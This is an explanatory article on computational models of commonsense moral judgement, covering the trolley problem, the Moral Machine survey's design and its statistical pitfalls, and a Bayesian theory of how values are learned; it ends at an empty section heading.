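# Computational models of commonsense moral judgement and the Moral Machine experiment

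## Moral dilemmas and what it means to model a judgement

A computational model of moral judgement is a formula or set of rules that takes a description of a situation and returns either a verdict or the probability that a person would reach that verdict. Psychologists and computer scientists build these models mostly for moral dilemmas, situations in which every option leaves somebody harmed. They try to reproduce commonsense moral judgement, the verdict an ordinary person gives without applying an explicit ethical theory. Their largest source of data is the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some researchers who work with such data also hope to use their models to guide machines.

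The dilemmas predate the models and come from a dispute in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several.

### The trolley problem

The British philosopher Philippa Foot compared two cases in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. In the other, a mob holds five hostages and demands that a judge produce the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most people would be appalled at framing the innocent man. She wanted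 to know what difference between the cases could justify judging them differently.

One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists had long used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the claim that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The tram driver foresees a death, but his plan would work just as well if the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, whereas the judge's plan depends on the execution. Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but came to prefer the view that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. On this view, the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, while the judge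 would have to injure one man to help five others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson found a case that Foot's account does not fit. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the decision to a bystander standing by a switch instead of to the driver. If the bystander does nothing, he lets the five die rather than killing them, but if he throws the switch, he kills one. Foot's account implies that he ought to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it. She contrasted this with the footbridge case, in which a trolley is heading for five workmen and the only way to stop it is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. Everyone she asked said that pushing him would be impermissible.

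Thomson's own explanation rests on rights. The bystander redirects a threat from five people to one by turning a trolley, which in itself wrongs nobody. Whoever pushes the man off the bridge also redirects the threat, but does it by shoving him, which infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm. Thomson also considered a simpler explanation, that the pusher uses the man as a means and the bystander does not, but she rejected it because of a third case, the loop. In this case, the side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of the one workman on it stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman's body just as the pusher needs the large man's, yet Thomson could not believe that the extra track made a major moral difference.

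Her evidence about what people think came from asking around informally. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented the three cases in random order to 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website and asked what the man in each picture should do. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. Support for the sacrifice followed the same order in all 42 countries.

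The footbridge figure is far from Thomson's unanimous "no". The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the levels of acceptance may not hold for whole populations. Awad and colleagues also point to other data in which acceptance of footbridge-style sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes experiments in which people often judged a dilemma differently depending on whether they saw it before or after the dilemma it was paired with. Awad and colleagues randomised the order, which spreads this effect across the cases but does not remove it.

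All three cases set five lives against one, so a model that only counts lives cannot explain why people judge them differently. A model also has to allow for disagreement, since the footbridge case divided this sample almost in half, and for levels of acceptance that differ from country to country while the order of the cases stays the same.

### Predicting, explaining, recommending

People build models of this pattern with different aims, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. A model can predict which option people will choose in a case they have not yet answered. It can explain the choice by describing the mental process that produced it, including what people noticed, whether they followed a rule, and how much an emotional reaction contributed. Or it can recommend what a person or a machine ought to do.

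Predictions and explanations are descriptive claims about what people judge to be right and how they come to judge it. Recommendations are normative claims about what is right or what someone should do. Getting from a description to a recommendation requires a further premise that survey data cannot supply, for example that cars ought to do what most people would choose.

The loop case shows how the philosopher's question differs from the psychologist's. Thomson knew that some people felt more uneasy about turning the trolley when the track looped back, but she overruled that unease because she was asking what the bystander may do and could see no good reason for the extra track to matter. A philosopher is entitled to do that, but the nine-percentage-point difference between switch and loop in the data of Awad and colleagues is part of what a psychologist has to explain, whether or not there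 is a good reason for it. The doctrine of double effect also raises both kinds of question. Foot asked whether the difference between aiming at a death and merely foreseeing it matters morally in itself. A psychologist can ask whether people's minds track that difference, and they may do so even if the doctrine is false.

Researchers quite often shift between these aims. Because the order of the three cases was the same everywhere, Awad and colleagues thought it appropriate to explain it by basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offered no evidence for this. The objection seems fair, because a shared pattern of verdicts shows that the verdicts have something common behind them but not what it is. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision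 Making*, pursue all three aims at once. They test how well their model predicts Moral Machine answers, write that it "well-describes how the human mind processes moral dilemmas", and present it as a step towards vehicles with human moral values. Their test is direct evidence only for the claim about prediction.

### Features, weights and utility

The model of Kim and colleagues has a simple core. It begins by describing each outcome of a dilemma through its features, such as how many of the people saved are old, how many are female, how many are doctors, and how many were crossing on a red light. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts for or against the outcome. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is the outcome's utility:

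u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the features and the w's the weights. "Utility" here means only a number such that people choose higher-valued outcomes more often. It does not measure anybody's welfare or happiness. (Kim and colleagues call the weights "moral principles", which is a grand name for them.)

People do not always choose the option with the higher utility, and two people with the same weights may answer differently, so the model turns utilities into probabilities. Let U be the utility of acting minus the utility of not acting. The probability that a person chooses to act is then

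P = 1/(1 + e^(−U))

where e is the constant 2.718…. This is the logistic choice rule. When the two options have equal utility, U is zero and P is one half. As U grows P approaches 1, and as U falls below zero P approaches 0, but it never quite reaches either.

For example, suppose that saving any person has a utility of 0.5, and that saving a child adds 0.3. A car can swerve, which saves an adult and a child, or stay in its lane, which saves one adult. Swerving has a utility of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3, and staying has 0.5. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that about 69 people in a hundred would choose to swerve, and 31 would choose to stay.

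The formula uses only the difference, so whatever the two options have in common cancels out. The size of the weights also matters. If every weight in the example were twice as large, the difference would be 1.6 and the probability about 0.83. The relative importance of children and adults would not change, but people would be choosing more consistently. Large weights can therefore mean that people agree with one another or that each person's own answers vary little, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which.

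### How a model can predict well and still be wrong

Researchers can't observe the weights, so they estimate them by looking for values that make people's actual choices probable. This is called fitting the model. A model with enough weights can match almost any set of answers after the fact, including accidental ones, so researchers usually hold some answers back to test it. Out-of-sample accuracy is the share of these held-out choices that the model predicts correctly. A Moral Machine session has thirteen scenarios, and Kim and colleagues fitted their model to each respondent's first eight answers and tested it on the other five.

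A model's accuracy should be compared with both chance and the best achievable score, because 70% can be poor on one set of dilemmas and close to the maximum on another. Guessing gets half of all two-way choices right on average, and a perfect score is usually impossible. If 69% of people swerve in the invented case and nothing distinguishes them from the 31% who stay, the best policy is to predict "swerve" every time, which is right 69% of the time.

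A model can predict judgements very accurately without identifying the mental process behind them. The switch and footbridge cases differ in at least two respects, as Awad and colleagues point out. The large man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. The footbridge case also requires personal force, because somebody has to push the man. One modeller might give a negative weight to using a death as a means, and another might give the same weight to personal force. Under the choice rule, the 81% in the switch case corresponds to a utility difference of 1.45 and the 51% in the footbridge case to 0.04, so both modellers need a penalty of 1.41. Their predictions will be identical for any number of new people answering those two cases. If only one of the two features affects people's judgements, at most one modeller is right, and testing accuracy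 on these cases cannot show which.

The loop case separates them, because it uses the workman's body but involves no pushing.

| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for using a death as a means | 81% | 51% | 51% |
| Penalty for personal force | 81% | 81% | 51% |
| Both penalties (0.51 and 0.90) | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| Average answer in 42 countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |

With either penalty alone, the model's prediction for the loop case is far off. The model with both penalties matches every figure, but this is to be expected, since it has three adjustable numbers (a starting value and two penalties) and only three figures to match. The loop case can also be described in more than one way. Many people find it hard to say whether the workman's death is intended or merely foreseen, and a modeller who counted it as half a means would get different weights.

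Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the two features separately. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on responses to dilemmas, reports an experiment that did this with modified versions of the switch and footbridge cases. People found the harm least acceptable when the agent both intended it and applied personal force to the victim. This result counts against a model with only one of the two penalties, but it does not show whether the penalties add up, as in the table, or whether each increases the other.

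### Rules instead of weights

A verdict can also be modelled as the result of applying rules rather than adding up weights. The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed that people judge by rules they cannot state, much as they can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the grammar. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, models this on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. On his account, people are intuitive lawyers who first work out what was done, to whom, and with what intention, and then apply legal rules to the result. He argues that tacit knowledge of two rules can explain an indefinitely large class of trolley cases: a prohibition on intentional battery (roughly, deliberately striking or handling someone without consent) and the principle of double effect. The rules forbid pushing the large man because this is a battery and the means to the rescue. They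 permit throwing the switch because it kills the workman only as a side effect.

Mikhail presents this as an alternative to the view of the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, who trace moral intuitions to inherited social and emotional responses interacting with a general capacity for abstract reasoning. He also holds that the moral faculty is innate, though he calls the evidence for this modest and inconclusive. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, finds it unpersuasive. People might still judge by unstated rules if the faculty were not innate. They could have learned the rules from parents and neighbours, and a model of the rules would look the same.

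A grammar of this kind classifies an act as "permissible" or "forbidden" and doesn't produce a figure like 51%. To fit the footbridge data, it needs an explanation of why people who share the same rules disagree. Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they produce on a given occasion. Moral disagreement could similarly be attributed to performance, but this risks dismissing any result that doesn't fit the grammar as a performance error.

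Rules and weights also lead to different predictions when more lives can be saved. Suppose that the 1.45 in the switch case comes entirely from the net saving of four lives, at about 0.36 a life. The footbridge penalty of 1.41 then offsets the saving of roughly four lives, and if pushing the man would save twenty people instead of five, the weighing model predicts that more than 99% would push. A strict prohibition gives the same answer for twenty as for five. However, a modeller can always imitate a prohibition with a penalty too large for the numbers in the study to outweigh. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the number of lives over a wide range, and the three classic cases all set five lives against one.

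## The Moral Machine survey and what its choices showed

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) tried to measure nine preferences at once, including how people weigh a child against an adult and a law-abiding pedestrian against a jaywalker. Answers to the classic trolley cases reveal little about such preferences. They opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016 and analysed the answers it had collected by December 2017. By then about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made 39.61 million decisions, or roughly 17 each.

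The team wanted so many answers because combining nine attributes produces millions of possible scenarios, and because comparing countries requires enough answers from each one. They therefore built the survey as an online game whose results people could share with friends. This attracted a very large number of participants, but the researchers had no control over who joined.

### What users saw

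Every dilemma concerns a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill one group of characters, and if it swerves, it will kill another. Users saw drawings of the two outcomes and clicked on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" They could open a written description if the drawings were unclear. Users knew for certain who the characters were and who would die. They could not tell the car to treat the two groups alike, an option that other researchers later offered.

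Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty possible characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, a male and female athlete, a male and female executive, a male and female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Users answered dilemmas in sessions of thirteen. In each session, the software generated one dilemma entirely at random and built the other twelve around six dimensions, with two dilemmas for each.

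| Dimension | How the software built the two groups |
|---|---|
| Species | Pets against the same number of humans |
| Number | One group against an identical group with one to four extra characters |
| Age | Younger characters against the same number of older ones, matched by sex |
| Fitness | Less fit characters against the same number of fitter ones, matched by sex |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts, such as a female doctor against a male doctor |
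| Social status | Characters of lower perceived status against the same number of higher-status ones |

For each of these dilemmas, the software also randomly set which group would die if the car did nothing, whether both groups were pedestrians or one was inside the car, and whether there was a crossing signal and, if so, whether it was green or red. These three attributes multiply the number of possible scenarios by 18, to about 26 million. The number dilemmas account for 82% of the combinations of characters, while the age dilemmas have only 461.

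Some labels are broader than they sound. "Young" means the younger of the two groups, so an age dilemma might set children against adults, adults against elderly people, or a boy and a man against a man and an elderly man. In the number dilemmas, the extra characters could be any of the survey's characters, including pets, so a user might have to choose between a doctor and a doctor with a dog. Only the one random dilemma in each session could set two elderly people against one child. For social status, Awad and colleagues compared only homeless people with executives, because criminals, doctors and pregnant women differ from other characters in more than status.

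### The average marginal component effect

A user who saves a girl and lets an elderly man die may have chosen by age or sex, or may have wanted the car to stay in its lane. A single answer can't show which. Over millions of randomly assembled dilemmas, however, the attributes other than age even out between younger and older groups. The younger group is crossing on red, or is in the car's path, about as often as the older group. If users still spare the younger group more often, its age must be the reason.

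This method is called conjoint analysis. Respondents choose between options that differ in several attributes at once, and the researcher then estimates how much each attribute affected the choices. Awad and colleagues took their version from political science. *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) defined the quantity reported in the Moral Machine study and showed how to estimate it without assuming a particular model of how people choose.

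The quantity is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one attribute of that group changes and the other attributes vary at random. For age:

AMCE = P(users spare the younger group) − P(users spare the older group)

where P stands for a probability averaged over all the other attributes. One group in every age dilemma is younger and the other older, so the two probabilities add up to one. The published AMCE for age is 0.49, which means that users spared the younger group in about 74.5% of cases and the older group in 25.5%. An AMCE of zero would mean an even split, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that everyone always spared the younger group.

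An AMCE is a difference between two observed frequencies, so it can change when the mix of dilemmas changes. This distinguishes it from a weight in the logistic model, which could in principle carry over to new dilemmas.

The calculation assumes that a user's answer does not depend on the dilemmas that came before it, or on which outcome appeared on the left of the screen. Awad and colleagues checked both assumptions against the data and found the effects stable. The website ended every session with a summary comparing the user's choices with everyone else's, which might have influenced later answers, so they also repeated the analysis with only each user's first complete session. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same.

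### The nine preferences

The published chart shows the nine effects as bars without printed values, but the text gives figures for age and for staying on course. Those figures and the order of the bars limit what the other seven values could be.

| Order | Users tended to spare | Rather than | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | Pets | At least 0.49 |
| 2 | More characters | Fewer characters | At least 0.49 |
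| 3 | The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| 4 | Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| 5 | People of higher status | People of lower status | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| 6 | The fit | The large | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| 7 | Females | Males | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| 8 | Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| 9 | Those who live if the car stays on course | Those who live if it swerves | 0.06 |

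Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest preferences could serve as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics, although the preference for sparing the young conflicts with German ethics rules that prohibit distinctions by age. The preference for staying on course is surprisingly weak, given how much importance philosophers have attached to the difference between killing and letting die. Its AMCE of 0.06 means users chose inaction in about 53% of dilemmas.

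The order of the effects depends partly on the design. The team added a small number of dilemmas late in the survey with the same kind of character on both sides, such as children against children, but excluded them from the main analysis to keep the nine attributes comparable. Suppose half of the age dilemmas had been of this kind. In those, users would have spared any given young group half the time whatever they thought about age, and the AMCE for age would have dropped from 0.49 to about 0.25 even though users' preferences were the same. Awad and colleagues expected such dilemmas to halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender, to raise those of legality, position and inaction, and to leave the effect of number unchanged. The data therefore show that users cared about both youth and obedience to signals, but not how much one outweighs the other.

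The researchers also ranked individual characters, using about a million answers in which a character appeared alone. They compared how often users spared each character with how often they spared an ordinary adult. From most to least spared, the order was baby, girl, boy, pregnant woman, male doctor, female doctor, female athlete, female executive, male athlete, male executive, large woman, large man, homeless person, elderly man, elderly woman, dog, criminal, cat.

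The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult man or woman. The age effect of 0.49 compares groups that faced each other in the same dilemma, whereas the 0.15 compares how often a girl and an adult were spared against whichever characters each happened to face.

### Why an AMCE is not a majority vote

It is tempting to read a positive AMCE for the young as "most people prefer to spare the young". This doesn't follow.

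Suppose 60% of people want to save the larger group, and favour the old only when the numbers are equal. The other 40% always favour the young. Suppose also that the numbers are equal in half of all cases, and that in the other half the larger group is young as often as it is old.

| Case | How often it occurs | Choice of the 60% | Choice of the 40% | Share who spare the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
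| Equal numbers | 50% | Old | Young | 40% |
| More young people | 25% | Young | Young | 100% |
| More old people | 25% | Old | Young | 40% |

Overall, people spare the young in 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of cases. The AMCE is therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in favour of the young, but if people voted on whom to save when numbers are equal, the old would win 60 to 40. The average reflects the minority's preference because age decides all of the minority's choices but only half of the majority's.

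The real age dilemmas always had the same number of people on each side, so numbers could not have had this effect, but other attributes could have. For example, a user might first spare whoever was crossing on green and consider age only when the signals did not settle the choice.

Political scientists have argued about this property because they use conjoint experiments to study what voters want in a candidate. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference, even when every respondent is rational. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces one of their examples, which has five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care mainly about party and prefer a man when the party is the same. The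 other two rank both women above both men. If each man runs against each woman, men win three of the four contests, but the AMCE favours women because it follows the votes, and women receive 11 of the 20.

The AMCE correctly measures how an attribute changes the average share of choices, which is what someone predicting a candidate's share of the vote needs to know. But it combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, and the two cannot be separated using the AMCE alone.

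An AMCE limits how many people can hold the opposite preference. If the other attributes help each side equally often, people who favour the old when everything else is equal will spare the young at most half the time. Let q be their share of the population, and suppose that everyone else always spares the young. The young then survive in at most q/2 + (1 − q) of cases, so the AMCE can't be larger than 1 − q. With an AMCE of 0.49, at most 51% of people can favour the old, and even that would require age to have almost no influence on those people's choices. We can therefore conclude fairly safely that most users favoured the young. We can't conclude the same for the weakest effects, since an AMCE of 0.06 is compatible with as many as 94% of people leaning the other way.

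### Differences between respondents

After a session, users could fill in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views, and the analysis includes 492,921 who did. Awad and colleagues estimated how each of these six characteristics related to each of the nine preferences, and every coefficient was below 0.1. Two of the largest coefficients showed that men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, and that more religious respondents were more inclined to spare humans over pets.

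The article prints these two effects as 0.06% and 0.09%, but the figures more likely mean six and nine percentage points, since the regressions predict a probability between 0 and 1. An effect of 0.06% would be smaller than the standard error that the researchers report for age in the much larger full data set. A six-point gap between men and women is small compared with the preference for sparing the young, but it is not trivial for the preference for sparing women, which is one of the weaker ones.

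The researchers also split the respondents into two groups by each characteristic, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive. All nine preferences had the same direction in every subgroup. Women favoured female characters more than men did, but men favoured them too. Subgroup averages can agree even when the people within each subgroup differ a great deal, and an AMCE does not measure that disagreement. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that policymakers can do without information about individual variation.

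### Differences between countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They converted these to standard scores, which show how far a country lies above or below the average country, and then grouped the countries by hierarchical clustering. This method starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that add least to within-group variation when combined. It produced three large clusters.

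The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other Far Eastern countries, as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Preferences for the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and the fit. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, to about the same extent.

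The same clusters appeared when the researchers used only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them. The clusters also roughly match the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to surveys about values.

The clustering calls for some caution because it uses standard scores, which give every attribute the same influence. The slight preference for staying on course therefore counts as much as the strong preference for humans over pets. Some countries also have very small samples. If each of 101 respondents answers two age dilemmas, a country contributes about 200 answers on age, and chance alone could move its AMCE by 0.12 in either direction. The broad division into three clusters is more trustworthy than the position of any one country with a small sample.

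The researchers then looked for national characteristics that correlate with countries' moral preferences. They report Spearman's ρ (rho), which compares two rankings of the same countries and equals 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Characteristic of the country | Moral Machine result | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
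| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing females | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from American preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

Most of these relationships have plausible explanations. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, which might explain why their members favour the young less. People who live with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, so they may be more forgiving of jaywalkers. Living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or egalitarian norms may influence both the economy and people's answers. Awad and colleagues, who suggest both explanations for the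 link with inequality, do not claim to know the cause, but they report that the relationships persist in regressions controlling for several other factors.

All the correlations are moderate at best. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Neighbouring countries also share religion, language and history, so the 87 countries provide fewer than 87 independent pieces of evidence.

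### The classic trolley cases in 42 countries

The switch, loop and footbridge results described earlier came from Classic mode, a separate part of the same website that opened in June 2017. Awad and colleagues published the first 20 months of data in 2020. They analysed only the 70,000 people who had answered all three cases, and only countries with at least 200 such people. The dilemmas involve a man in blue and a trolley rather than a car in traffic, so they provide some check on whether the differences between countries are specific to self-driving cars.

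Acceptance fell from switch to loop to footbridge in every country. The gap between switch and loop varied a good deal among countries with small samples but converged on one small value as the samples grew, as would be expected if the variation were due to chance. The gap between loop and footbridge was about twice as large, and among countries with large samples it varied more than the first gap did, so the researchers infer that culture strongly influences how people judge pushing the man.

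The researchers were especially interested in relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships. Earlier experiments had found that people who endorse sacrificing one person to save several seem less trustworthy to others. Where friends are hard to replace, appearing untrustworthy is risky, so people might avoid expressing such a view or even holding it. In the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, its correlation with acceptance of the sacrifice was 0.67 for switch, 0.56 for loop and 0.64 for footbridge. The link persisted when they controlled for individualism, wealth and religiosity.

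Asian countries accounted for most of this pattern. The correlations among them alone were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, but there were so few Asian countries that the 95% confidence interval for the loop case runs from 0.05 to 0.98. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was still too early to draw a clear causal link.

The study also found that Americans are among the Westerners most willing to accept the sacrifice, while Chinese and Japanese people are among the least willing in Asia. Earlier comparisons of the United States with China or Japan therefore probably exaggerated the general difference between East and West.

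### Who answered

Neither survey used a random sample of the world's population. Participants came because they had heard of the website, and those who finished a session were willing to decide whom a car should kill. Of the Moral Machine users who gave their details, 27% were women, and most had gone through college and were in their twenties or thirties. The sample for the classic cases was similar. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. On average, they were also fairly progressive and not very religious.

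A large sample does not solve this problem. The standard error for the age effect is 0.0008, but that reflects only the chance variation from having a limited number of answers. If volunteers differ from everyone else, recruiting more of them gives a more precise estimate of what volunteers think. The worldwide effects also pool all the decisions, so countries with more visitors count for more. The country with the most respondents supplied 448,125, almost a fifth of the total.

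Awad and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and defend the data in two ways. The more direct is post-stratification, which gives more weight to the answers of groups that the sample under-represents. Suppose women are half of a population but a quarter of the respondents, and women spare the female group 60% of the time while men spare it 52% of the time. The unadjusted average is 54%, and giving women and men equal weight raises it to 56%. The researchers adjusted the United States data this way, matching their respondents to census figures on gender, age, income and education. All the effects kept their direction and order except the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

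The adjustment addresses the most obvious objection, that the results merely record the opinions of young men. But it works only if the women who visited the website answer as other women of the same age, income and education would. The data cannot confirm this, and there are reasons to doubt it, because people who enjoy such games, or who are willing to rank lives at all, may tend to hold particular moral views. The census data did not cover religion or politics. The researchers could also use only the Americans who had completed the optional survey, which added a second round of self-selection.

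A new sample is a better test of whether the Moral Machine's results extend beyond its visitors than any reweighting of the old one. *Life and death decisions* describes an experiment that recruited different participants and varied one feature at a time instead of several together. When participants had to choose which group to save, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide effects. Those effects are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the people who found the website, although both samples were volunteers and may share some biases.

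The other defence is that the differences between countries correspond to independently established cultural groupings and economic statistics. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the answers must contain real information about the countries. The pattern is much weaker evidence that the survey correctly measured how strong each country's preferences are. If volunteers everywhere spared the young ten percentage points more often than their compatriots would, the ranking of countries and every value of ρ would stay the same.

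The pattern also does not rule out that selection differs from country to country. Where few people are online, those who play an internet game about self-driving cars are probably less typical of the population than where nearly everyone is online. Internet access also tends to rise with GDP, one of the characteristics in the correlations. Some of the relationship between a country's wealth and its attitude to jaywalkers could therefore come from differences in who visited the website. The post-stratification covered only the United States, so it cannot be used to estimate how much.

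## A model that infers individual and group values from a few choices

An AMCE averages the choices of many people, so researchers cannot use it to infer what any one of them values. A full Moral Machine session yields only thirteen answers per person, which reveal little on their own. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated everyone's weights together, so that each respondent's answers also helped to estimate the weights of the others. They took the idea from a theory about children, who face a similar shortage of evidence.

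### Learning whom to value

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, ask how children learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. Children see a few people make a few choices, and adults rarely explain the principles behind them. Yet children form opinions about situations they have never seen, involving people they have never met. Imitation would not explain these opinions, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that children infer the principles behind other people's behaviour.

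The theory describes those principles with a utility function which, unlike the one for the Moral Machine, does contain people's welfare. Let Rᵢ be the welfare that person i gets from an outcome. For a completely selfish person, Rᵢ is the whole of her utility. The utility of someone who also cares about others is

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

where the sum runs over everybody else. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about other people in general, and αᵢⱼ sets how much she cares about person j. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this utility recursive because one person's utility contains the utilities of others. Applying the formula again would make her care about the people whom j cares about as well.

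Nobody could learn a separate α for every person alive, so the theory derives it from relationships:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚfₚ(i, j)

Each f equals 1 if i and j have a particular relationship and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight that i gives to that relationship. The term φ represents any feeling towards j that the relationships do not explain. The theory has six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (between friends, for example) and indirect reciprocity (between members of a wider cooperative community). The value of γ is one minus the weight on self.

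Suppose Anna gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.2 to her in-group and 0.1 to all people. Her sister comes under the last three principles and so has an α of 0.6, while a foreign stranger has an α of 0.1. Anna can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 30. Helping her sister changes her utility by 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 30 = 6.8, and helping the stranger changes it by 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = −2.2. She will probably help her sister but not the stranger.

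An observer can infer a person's weights from such choices. An observer who has seen Anna make sacrifices for her sister and her cousin can expect her to do the same for a brother the observer has never met. The theory treats this as Bayesian inference. The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible set of weights before any evidence, and multiplies each probability by how likely Anna's choices would be if she had those weights. The products, rescaled to add up to one, form the posterior, which gives the observer's updated probabilities for Anna's weights.

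The inference is hierarchical because the prior depends on Anna's group. The observer assumes that each member's weights vary around a group average, and must infer both the average and each member's weights from the members' behaviour. For example, people in one society may all put their own siblings first, although the siblings differ from family to family.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. A simulated learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by its own kin and group. It soon estimated those agents' weights well, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. It also quickly identified the members of the cooperative community, but it identified friendships more slowly and with more mistakes.

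The simulation shows that such inference is feasible, but 500 observations are not especially few. The learner also had two advantages that children may lack. It started with the correct six principles, and the agents it observed chose by the same formula it used to interpret their choices.

### Copying values and revising them

Knowing what other people value does not settle what a learner should value herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that two motives do. One is external alignment, the wish to share the values of the people one cares about. A learner L chooses her weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

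−Σᵢ α_Lᵢ Σₚ (w_Lₚ − wᵢₚ)²

The score for a learner's weights falls as they move away from other people's weights, and falls fastest for the people she values most. The α's measure how much she cares about each person. If they stay fixed, her best choice is an average of the other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to their α. Suppose a girl cares three times as much about her mother as about a neighbour, and that the mother gives kin a weight of 0.5 and the neighbour 0.1. The girl's own weight on kin becomes (3 × 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4. Her new weights may lead her to care about more people, so she repeats the calculation until her weights stop changing.

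Averaging can spread a value through a society, but it cannot explain how people come to value a group that nobody around them valued before. The theory explains this through internal alignment, the wish to hold principles that fit one's feelings about particular people. For example, a father who regards gay people as an out-group might discover that his own child is gay. His principles would then give the child less value than his feelings do, and he could reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to all people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that he could also remove it in other ways, such as making an exception for his child or loving the child less.

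They also simulated learning over generations, with each set of learners becoming the adults whom the next set observes. The agents began with strong weights on kin and in-group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to an agent picked at random, impartial principles dominated after three generations, but when 5% did so, little changed. When attachments instead followed everyday contact, which was mostly within the group, the change took around ten generations even with a quarter of agents forming them. Without internal alignment, almost nothing changed.

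These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not compare them with the history of any society. They describe their formulas as provisional and name several limitations. The theory puts all welfare on a single scale, although people may refuse to trade some values against others, and it has no notion of proportion, which judgements about merit and punishment require.

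### From relationships to characters

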